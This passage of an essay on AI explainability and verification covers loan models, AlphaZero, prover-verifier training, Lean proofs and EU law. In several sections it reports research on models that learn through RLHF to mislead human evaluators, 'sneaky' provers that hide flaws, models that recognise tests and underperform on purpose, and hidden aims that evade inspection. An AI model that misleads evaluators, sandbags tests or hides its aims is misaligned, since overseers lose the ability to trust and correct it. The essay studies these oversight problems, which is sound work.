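Yampolskiy and Schwartz both compare explanations with the whole system. By that standard every explanation fails, including the ones people give each other. But as with chains of thought, whether an omission matters depends on what the listener needs the explanation for. The mortgage system's two-fact answer is bad if an applicant could fix both facts and still not get the loan, but not merely because it leaves out the other 98.

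How easily people can follow an explanation also depends on the question it answers. Suppose the mortgage system simply adds up the effects of its 100 facts. It gives one applicant a risk of 22 percent, which is too high, and her neighbour 17 percent, which is low enough. They differ in only three facts. Her newer job adds 3 points to her risk compared with his, her larger debt adds 2.5, and her longer time at the same address takes off 0.5, which accounts for the whole gap of 5 points. The other 97 facts are the same for both, so the bank can leave them out and still completely answer the question "Why him and not me?"

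In a neural network, the effect of one fact can depend on others. The effect of a new job, for example, may depend on the applicant's age, or on her age and savings together. An account of the whole network would have to cover such combinations, and 100 facts make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Comparing the applicant with her neighbour involves far fewer. Each of the three facts can take either her value or the neighbour's, which gives eight combinations, and the bank can run all eight through the model to see which changes would have got her the loan. The number of runs depends only on how many facts differ, so a larger or more capable model wouldn't need more.

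This kind of answer holds for these two people but may not hold for the next applicant. If the files included letters or bank statements, they could differ in hundreds of ways, and there would be too many combinations to list. The eight runs also don't show why the model treats a new job as a risk. A banker could probably guess, but if the model has found a pattern that no banker knows, people may not understand even a short, accurate answer. Schwartz's argument is strongest in this case, and one experiment has tested something close to it.

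### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

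Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many ways the game could continue. The researchers also used comparison here, setting the line it preferred against worse lines it had considered. They searched its activations for patterns that were consistently stronger or consistently weaker along the preferred line, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They then used positions that illustrated each concept to try to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves. This step eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. Another filter removed 27.1 percent of the rest because they weren't distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games, leaving about 17 of every 1,000. The rejected concepts weren't necessarily too difficult for people, since some were already familiar and others applied to only a single position.

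The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for those puzzles, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved. One went from 0 of 12 correct to 5, and two others went from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 of 16 to 7.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3. A full explanation of AlphaZero's choice would have to cover its network and its whole search, but the reason for preferring g5 to e3 takes only a few sentences. The bishop ends up on e3 either way, and the only difference is that Black's pawn has advanced one square, to h6. This exposes Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop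 and still stand better. If the pawn hasn't moved, the same sacrifice loses. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

The study was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary positions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier puzzles. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but chose another. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle about giving up a pawn to gain space, then rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same concept. People also supplied the reasons in words, so nobody can be sure that gaining space was why AlphaZero gave up the pawn.

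Even so, Schwartz's cat, which could never learn calculus, seems the wrong comparison for chess, because grandmasters could apply some of AlphaZero's ideas after seeing a handful of examples. But these were among the best players alive, and the ideas were only slightly beyond what they already knew. An ordinary club player might have learned nothing from the same moves, so the result is more encouraging for a doctor working with a diagnostic system than for the patient.

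### Writing for a weaker reader

Researchers have also tried to train models to write solutions that people can follow more easily. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve primary-school maths problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

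The researchers then turned the training into a game. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. It earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong solutions in the sneaky role. In each round, the researchers train a verifier on the latest solutions from both roles, so that it learns to recognise wrong solutions that look convincing.

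Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and the contractors could judge them more quickly and reliably, even though the prover had been trained to convince only another model. By the end, people could judge them as easily as the untrained model's solutions, which were wrong much more often. But the prover was still less accurate than the model trained only on correct answers, a gap Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

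The contractors could presumably have solved these problems themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can follow reasoning beyond their own abilities. The solutions also weren't necessarily faithful explanations. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as how well a reader can check a solution, regardless of how the model found it. They suggest that developers might avoid the tax by separating a model's working from the proof it presents, though the reader would then get a justification rather than an explanation.

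People can misunderstand a model's reasoning even when it is written in plain language. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which steps in a model's written reasoning had influenced a later step. They had determined the correct answers with counterfactual tests. Participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42 percent of the time. Readers seem to assume that a model uses each sentence the way a person would.

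### Convincing but wrong

This section has so far assumed that the system is honest. But developers often train models on human approval, and people can approve only of what looks right to them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and the first model is trained to get high scores from the second.

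In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the story. In the other task, the model wrote short programs, and student programmers had ten minutes to test them. After the training, evaluators approved more answers, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. With one version of the training, evaluators accepted 65 percent of wrong answers to story questions, up from 41 percent, and 48 percent of wrong programs, up from 30 percent.

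The evaluators' comments helped explain why. Before the training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented statistics looked authoritative. Its faulty programs were more tangled, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. Models trained on correctness instead of approval misled people far less.

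Later work has cast serious doubt on the size of this effect. In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to about 87 percent of the questions. The second model, which scored the answers, was never given the stories, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer gained approval at the expense of accuracy.

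The researchers who repeated Wen and colleagues' experiment covered only one of its three versions and didn't repeat the tests with people. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But the original figures are no longer good evidence of how much ordinary training makes models mislead people.

The flaws resemble a large capability gap. The model learned to persuade when it couldn't find the right answer and its judge couldn't recognise one. Chandna and colleagues could solve this by showing both the whole story, but judges far less capable than the system may have all the information and still be unable to use it. Even then, persuasion isn't inevitable. When Chandna and colleagues gave the newer model the shortened stories again, it learned very little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its approval rose.

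### Better decisions or just more agreement

An explanation should help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people, who judged whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw a neutral, fairly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

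The explanations didn't make people's decisions noticeably more accurate. People who saw a neutral explanation followed the model's prediction significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. In a further analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at sensing when it was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off.

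*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments whose results depended on the task. In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37 percent right unaided and 50 percent after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but not more accurate (49 percent). A second experiment with 100 people also found no significant benefit from explanations.

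The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, chosen so that the AI was right 60 percent of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 percent right. Those who read explanations from ChatGPT-5 got 72.5 percent right, which was better than the AI alone and better than people who read explanations by human experts. People with the ChatGPT-5 explanations corrected 47.5 percent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5 percent for people who saw only the answers. Explanations can therefore help a lot, although people who read them still failed to correct more than half of the mistakes.

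The results may differ between tasks because some explanations are easier to check than others. An argument about an LSAT question refers to a short passage, so a reader can compare each step with the text. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture, and an explanation of why a stranger will pass a course contains almost nothing a reader can check. But the first two experiments also used older models, whose explanations may have been worse.

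People often don't check explanations even when they can. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that links to sources can reduce over-reliance, but that few people look at the evidence behind them. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a language model can give to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

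Developers can train models to write explanations that improve people's decisions. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, asked visitors to a research website whether short texts came from a person or an AI. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 gave hints about features to look for, but no verdict. Language models are good at this task, but people who used their hints were right only 51.3 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The hints tended to list signs of human authorship even when an AI had written the text.

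Shu and colleagues used more than 21,000 of these decisions to train a model that predicts how people will respond to a given explanation. They then rewarded a second model for explanations that the first predicted would lead people to the right answer. In a new experiment, people who saw these explanations were right 63.8 percent of the time, at least 8 percentage points more than with explanations from models trained on human approval or on their own accuracy.

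That is encouraging, but the method needs thousands of cases where the right answer is known, and such cases are scarce for the decisions people most need help with. The same technique could also train a model to lead people to whatever answer its developer wanted. And an explanation can help people decide without being faithful to how the model reached its answer.

### Why a larger gap makes falsehoods harder to spot

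People catch a false explanation when part of it conflicts with something they know or can check. As systems become more capable, people can check less of what they say and have more trouble telling true explanations from false ones. More capable systems also make fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain are subtle. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the sneaky prover at first wrote solutions full of blunders and later wrote solutions with a single hidden flaw. A system that understands its listener well could also, as Yampolskiy warns, tailor a false explanation to that person's limitations.

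Suppose a system gives a true explanation 90 percent of the time, and a listener accepts 95 percent of the true ones. If the listener catches 80 percent of the false ones, only about 2 percent of the explanations they accept will be false. If they catch only 20 percent, the figure is almost 9 percent, hardly better than the 10 percent they would get by accepting everything. But they will probably feel better off, as the people who solved visual puzzles did.

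A more capable system may be wrong less often, which can more than make up for weaker checking. If its explanations were true 99 percent of the time and a listener caught only a fifth of the false ones, less than 1 percent of the explanations they accept would be false. Falsehoods are more dangerous when they aren't random, for instance when training has rewarded the system for hiding a particular kind of failure.

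### What an independent AI checker can add

Another AI system could do checks that people don't have the time or patience for, such as reading every line of a long explanation or rerunning a bank's model with different facts for every applicant. It may also be less easily swayed by who wrote something. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that people who weren't told who wrote the comments they read rated those with a logical fallacy 1.47 points lower than sound ones. When a label said that a human had written the comment, the difference shrank to 0.42 points. Labels had much less effect on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But GPT-5.2 rated comments with a fallacy only about 0.7 points lower than sound ones, whatever the label, so a checker can be more consistent than people without being stricter.

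The checker also has to be capable enough. Kirchner and colleagues' training worked when the verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. Training also worked poorly when the verifier was as large as the prover. The researchers suspect a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a similar model, but they may have chosen poor settings. All these verifiers learned from problems with known answers, which a checker of superhuman work would often lack.

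Using several checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three checkers each miss 10 percent of false explanations independently, a majority misses only 2.8 percent. If they all miss the same explanations, the majority still misses 10 percent. The essay on Ribbonfarm compares such voting to the backup systems in aircraft but doubts that AI systems differ enough for it to work. That doubt is reasonable because language models learn from much of the same text.

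A detector that reads a model's activations instead of its words may miss deception that training produces unintentionally. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. The detector did little better than chance on their own model, which had learned to mislead through training that rewarded approval.

An AI checker can't easily judge whether a person will understand an explanation, either. Shu and colleagues also trained a version of their system on the decisions of a language model standing in for a human reader. Its explanations helped real people less than those based on real people's decisions. A bank could use an AI checker to confirm that its explanations are accurate, but it would still have to find out from applicants whether they understood them.

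## When can checking the result replace an explanation?

Someone who can check an answer has less need to know where it came from. Verification means checking that an output or a system's performance is good enough, without needing to know how the system produced it. It is the strongest alternative to explanation, and it works best in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line and the proof's length or confident wording doesn't affect whether it passes.

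### Proofs that a computer can check

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any combination of values meets every condition. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm needs about 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero, so each extra variable multiplies the work by at least a constant factor. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that the exponent in the new algorithm grows only like n × log log n / √log n. This grows more slowly than n, so for large enough puzzles the exponent falls below cn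 however small c is.

Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation a day later. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, after writing 14 million tokens with no human input. The paper's web page carries the label "Human understanding: some parts".

Both refutations came with a proof in Lean, a language in which every definition and step is explicit enough for a program to test. A small core program, the kernel, does nothing except check proofs. It rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the AI that wrote the proof doesn't need to be reliable. Lean's logic is also simple enough for other people to write their own kernels, so nobody has to rely on a single program being free of bugs.

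The largest test of this method came on 20 November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second without stopping would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann Hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

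As Lean's manual warns, a successful check means something only if the formal theorem matches what people intend it to mean. If someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets to write that the two numbers must be prime, the proof becomes trivial and the kernel accepts it. The risk of such a mismatch was small for the Riemann Hypothesis, because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and two independent tools compared it with the theorem Alpöge had proved. The risk was larger for the hundreds of results OpenAI released on 6 October. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs,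 and 14 others had needed repairs.

Even so, this kind of checking can work when no one fully understands the result. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the startup Axiom Math used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages and which no one had fully understood. In the process, Axiom found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

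### Why mathematicians still wanted to understand

A Lean proof is hard to learn from, partly because much of it deals with things people consider obvious. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a short textbook proof that needs nᵏ to be smaller than 2ⁿ. On paper, mathematicians accept this without further argument because it holds for every large n. Lean requires separate treatment of the small cases, which for k = 3 means every n from 2 to 9. Another step in the same proof is so obvious that Fortnow left it out when he wrote the proof for readers, but it is very complicated to formalise.

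People can also check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a difficult manuscript as a new graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and he "had nothing." He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

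Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, giving up some of the algorithm's speed to make the argument easier to follow. A month later, Cook (2026) presented an even simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. These simpler refutations didn't make the result more certain in practice, but they made the method easier to use elsewhere. For instance, anyone who understands the algorithm can see that it doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Researchers had also derived many results by assuming the hypothesis was true. Those results have lost their support but may still be correct, and the Lean proof doesn't show which ones are.

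OpenAI seems to accept that producing a proof is only part of the work. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups that will make sense of them. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had already gone further in a declaration that Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for understanding, and that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could damage the field. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, add that an intelligible proof lets mathematicians see for themselves that a theorem is true.

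Other mathematicians are less worried. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, argues that writing formal proofs is itself a way of understanding mathematics (*Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). András Juhász of Oxford wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but he doesn't want to leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working (*AI and Mathematics*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

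This dispute is about what mathematics is for, and neither side needs a faithful account of what happened inside the model. A proof is a justification, and it holds even if the model would give a false account of how it found it. Checking can replace explanation so thoroughly in mathematics because mathematicians agree in advance on what counts as a correct proof, and because the kernel tests each answer. A bank has no such agreed standard for its lending decisions, and no kernel that can certify it was right to refuse a particular applicant.

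### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine is closer to the bank's situation, and the philosopher Alex John London used it to defend opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but researchers didn't discover how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades and still aren't sure why it works. London argues that opaque decisions are much more common in medicine than critics of AI realise. He holds that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and confirming it by experiment.

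His second reason for preferring evidence of results is that medical explanations are often wrong. In the 1980s, cardiologists had a convincing explanation for giving certain drugs to patients after a heart attack. Irregular heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death, and the drugs suppressed them. When researchers ran a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. A hospital would have saved lives by insisting on a trial instead of accepting the explanation.

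The comparison has limits. A trial verifies a treatment's average performance, whereas a Lean kernel verifies each proof. A hospital has good reason to use a diagnostic system that is right for 950 patients out of 1,000, but no patient can tell from that figure whether they are one of the other 50. A doctor who can see what the system relied on may be able to identify some of those 50, for example by noticing that it has mistaken a scar for a tumour. Aspirin also stays the same from year to year, but a developer may update a model, and a hospital may start using it on different patients. London partly anticipates this, since he would restrict a system to the task on which it has been shown to be accurate.

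### The Open-Box Fallacy

*The Open-Box Fallacy*, cited earlier for its comparison between AI systems and surgeons, extends this reasoning into a general test for authorising AI. Konrad and colleagues accept that evidence about a model's internals is useful when deciding whether to deploy it, which they call the open-box principle. The fallacy is to treat that evidence as the deciding condition. They argue that knowledge of the internals isn't necessary where someone can check the outputs independently, and that it isn't sufficient either, because people may understand a system perfectly and still use it for the wrong task, without monitoring it for failures or providing a way to appeal.

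Konrad and colleagues' main evidence that understanding a model isn't enough comes from a clinical study by Basu and colleagues. The researchers could detect hazards in the model's internal representations much better than its output reflected them, with a gap of 53 percentage points, and the methods they tried for correcting the model internally didn't fix this. But the result supports a narrower conclusion than the one Konrad and colleagues draw, because a hospital that could detect a hazard in those representations could withhold the answer and call a doctor without having to repair the model.

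Konrad and colleagues also want regulators to authorise particular uses of a model rather than the model itself, because a model's performance varies so much between tasks that look alike. In an experiment they cite, AI made management consultants faster and better at many tasks. But on one complex task beyond the AI's ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who didn't.

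What counts as a check depends on the use, and the paper distinguishes three classes of verifier. Formal verifiers, such as Lean or the rules of chess, give a decisive answer within a precisely defined system. Empirical verifiers, such as clinical trials and crash statistics, give a probable answer based on observation. Software tests are also empirical, since a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. Social-normative verifiers are institutions, such as courts and appeal bodies, that review decisions affecting people's rights or opportunities.

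Konrad and colleagues propose a measure called Verification Coverage, with six components, to show how well a given use is covered. They also grade existing institutions on these components, based on their own judgement rather than measurement. A high grade means that law, a binding process or routine practice already provides the component. A low grade means the component is limited, hard to use or not connected to the AI system at all.

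| Component | What it asks | Medicine | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use stays within the authorised task? | High | Medium |
| Verifier strength | Can anyone check the outputs, even as the model approaches its overseers' ability? | High | Low |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone notice failures or changes after release? | Low | Low |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | High | High |
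| Contestability | Can the people affected get reasons and appeal? | Medium | Low |
| Revocation readiness | Are there agreed triggers and procedures for withdrawing the system? | Medium | Low |

For a particular deployment, each component scores 1 if it is present and properly documented and 0 if it isn't. The overall result is the lowest score:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

If a hospital's system has every component except monitoring, its average is 0.83, but its VC is 0 and the hospital isn't allowed to use it. Konrad and colleagues reject averages because a strong component doesn't make up for a missing one. For example, an accurate system with no appeals process gives people no way to challenge its mistakes. A VC of 1 only makes a system eligible, and the responsible institution still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

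Monitoring is the weakest component in medicine. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that the documents for only 62 (9 percent) included a prospective study of how the device performed after it went on sale. Some manufacturers may monitor their devices without saying so in these documents. But the lack of reported studies is also a problem for London's argument, because the case for using a treatment nobody understands depends on somebody collecting the results.

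Criminal justice does much worse. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, subject to limits and cautions. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than the pooled guesses of people with no legal expertise, or than a simple model using only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Konrad and colleagues conclude that higher stakes call for stronger verification, not just more explanation. But the example also supports explanation, because if a rule this simple predicts equally well, a court can use one that the defendant can read without losing accuracy.

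The table has three grades but the rule has only two scores, and the paper doesn't say which score a medium grade gets. If a low grade counts as 0, all five fields that Konrad and colleagues examine would fail, including medicine, because each has at least one low grade. They seem willing to accept this, since they write that the lack of surveillance plans would directly block authorisation. A regulator who applied the rule immediately would have to withdraw most of the medical AI now on the market or give manufacturers time to comply.

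The fifth component matters most here because it covers whether the people affected can obtain reasons. Konrad and colleagues therefore leave room for some explanations. They object to making an account of the model's internals a condition of using it. A regulator could use their scheme to decide whether the bank may use its loan model, but an applicant who wanted to appeal would still need to know what decided the case.

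### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Checking a decision against its outcome is impossible when the decision prevents that outcome, as many do. A bank that refuses everyone with an estimated risk above 20 percent never learns whether those people would have repaid. Suppose its model gives applicants with foreign qualifications a risk of 22 percent when the true figure is 12 percent. The bank's records won't reveal the mistake, because they cover only the people it lent to. Lending to about 120 of these applicants chosen at random would usually be enough to tell 12 percent from 22, but the bank would have to wait years for the results. A court can't easily run the same test, because it would have to release defendants it considers dangerous.

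Rare disasters are also hard to test for. If a system handles 1,000 cases without a serious failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that it fails in fewer than about 3 cases in 1,000. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 cases without a failure. An explanation can reveal a failure before it happens. Engineers who knew that the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a single sensor could have predicted the effect of a broken sensor before any plane crashed.

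### Disagreement about what counts as a good result

People can see the same outcomes and still disagree about whether a system passed. Imagine a program that flags defendants as likely to reoffend, tested on two groups of 1,000. It flags 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second. In both groups, 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend, as do 20 percent of the people it doesn't flag.

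A flag therefore indicates the same chance of reoffending in each group, which is one argument that the program is fair. But among people who never reoffend, those in the first group are three times as likely to be flagged. The program flagged 200 of 600 such people in the first group, or 33 percent, and 80 of 720 in the second, or 11 percent. More data can't settle whether the program is fair, because the two sides disagree only about which number matters.

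Konrad and colleagues would sensibly leave such questions to social-normative verifiers. But a court or appeal body, unlike Lean checking a proof, listens to reasons and decides whether they are good enough. Verification can't replace explanation here because the court can't check the decision without one. It mostly needs an explanation of the rule and the people who chose it, and would learn little from the model's activations.

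### Conditions unlike the test

A system can also pass an honest test and then fail because the world has changed, or because using the system changes it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model, made of readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the data, because doctors considered asthma so dangerous that they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved them. If a hospital had used the rule to send asthma patients home, some would have died.

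Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern. The researchers caught the problem because they could read the rule, and any doctor could see that it made no sense as a guide to treatment. They rejected a neural network that had predicted deaths more accurately, since it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see. A trial in which the system decided who went home would also have exposed the mistake, but only by harming patients.

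This is the best case for explanation as a supplement to testing, and London's argument doesn't fully answer it. For Konrad and colleagues, verification includes limits on a model's use and monitoring afterwards, as well as testing on old records. Monitoring would have caught the asthma rule eventually, but it detects failures only after they happen. That is tolerable for a loan model that a bank can correct, but much less so for a hospital.

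### Systems that recognise a test

AI systems may behave differently when they are being tested, unlike drugs in a trial. Konrad and colleagues cite a study of how well Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Other research they cite found that language models can selectively underperform on tests of dangerous abilities when prompted or trained to. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and the developers of later models, including GPT-6 Astra, have had reason to worry about the same thing in their own models.

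If a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, a good result doesn't show how it will behave otherwise. Konrad and colleagues respond that a verification regime needs many kinds of evaluator. Technical experts, specialists in the field and the people affected would each look for the failures they are competent to detect, keep sensitive tests secret, and report disagreements instead of averaging them. This would help against a careless or self-interested evaluator. It would help less if the model can recognise all the tests, because even independent evaluators would then make the same mistake. Monitoring real use is a better remedy, since there is no test to recognise, but a system that misbehaved only when a valuable opportunity arose could look harmless until then.

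### The reply about hidden objectives

Critics can therefore object that people need to look inside a model to find out whether it has deceptive aims. Konrad and colleagues agree that inspecting the internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect such aims, and that it is necessary where no other signal is reliable. But they deny that it should be a universal condition for using AI, and they again cite the 53-point gap to show that understanding a model doesn't mean being able to control it.

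The concession is right, but it narrows their claim considerably. Knowledge of the internals is unnecessary only where outputs can be checked, and outputs don't settle whether a system is hiding its aims. Hidden aims hardly matter in a program that proves theorems, since a proof that passes the kernel is correct whatever the model's aims. But they could matter more than anything else in assessing a system with access to a company's computers.

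The 53-point gap doesn't answer the objection either. It shows that researchers could detect a problem without being able to correct it, but a regulator deciding whether to authorise a system only needs to detect the problem. If the system's internals revealed a hidden aim, the regulator could refuse authorisation even if nobody knew how to remove that aim.

Konrad and colleagues would have a stronger reply if they pointed out that such inspections are still unreliable. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that did little better than chance on a model that had learned, by accident, to mislead people. A regulator who demanded proof from a model's internals today might get a clean report that meant very little. But unreliable inspections don't make the other checks any better at finding hidden aims, so for some uses there may be no adequate check.

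Under their own rule, a use without a plausible verifier cannot be authorised to run autonomously, whatever its other strengths. The system may only advise a named person who takes responsibility for the decision. That is a reasonable default, but the person has to be able to catch the system's mistakes. Explanations helped people do that in Cohen and colleagues' experiment with law school questions, so explanations may be needed most when nobody can verify the adviser.

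## What does the law already require?

A bank in Vienna and a bank in Chicago that refuse the same loan may both have to explain the refusal, but for different reasons. In Europe, the duty to explain depends largely on how much of the decision a machine made, while in the United States the refusal itself is enough. Neither bank has to publish its model or have the model write the explanation.

### Decisions made by machine alone

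Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

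Under Article 15, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must provide it.

For years this right was weaker than it looked. Lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which isn't binding on its own. Many lenders also buy risk scores from credit agencies, so a lender could say it didn't know how the score was calculated, and the agency could say it hadn't refused anyone a loan.

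The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, first dealt with scores bought from another company in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, identified as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ the score and outlined its method, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

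The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the credit agency would not have had to explain the score to OQ, and the lender could not have explained it. The duty to comply with Article 22 can therefore fall on the credit agency, as Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*.

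The court didn't define "strongly". A bank that refuses everyone with an estimated risk above 20 percent clearly meets the test, while one whose officers overrule the estimate in a third of cases probably doesn't. This gives lenders a reason to put a person at the end of the process, although Europe's data protection authorities warn in their guidance that a token check doesn't count. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

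### What a customer in Austria could ask for

The dispute over the word "explanation" ended with the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. A phone company refused to give a customer, CK, a new or extended contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment and judged her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

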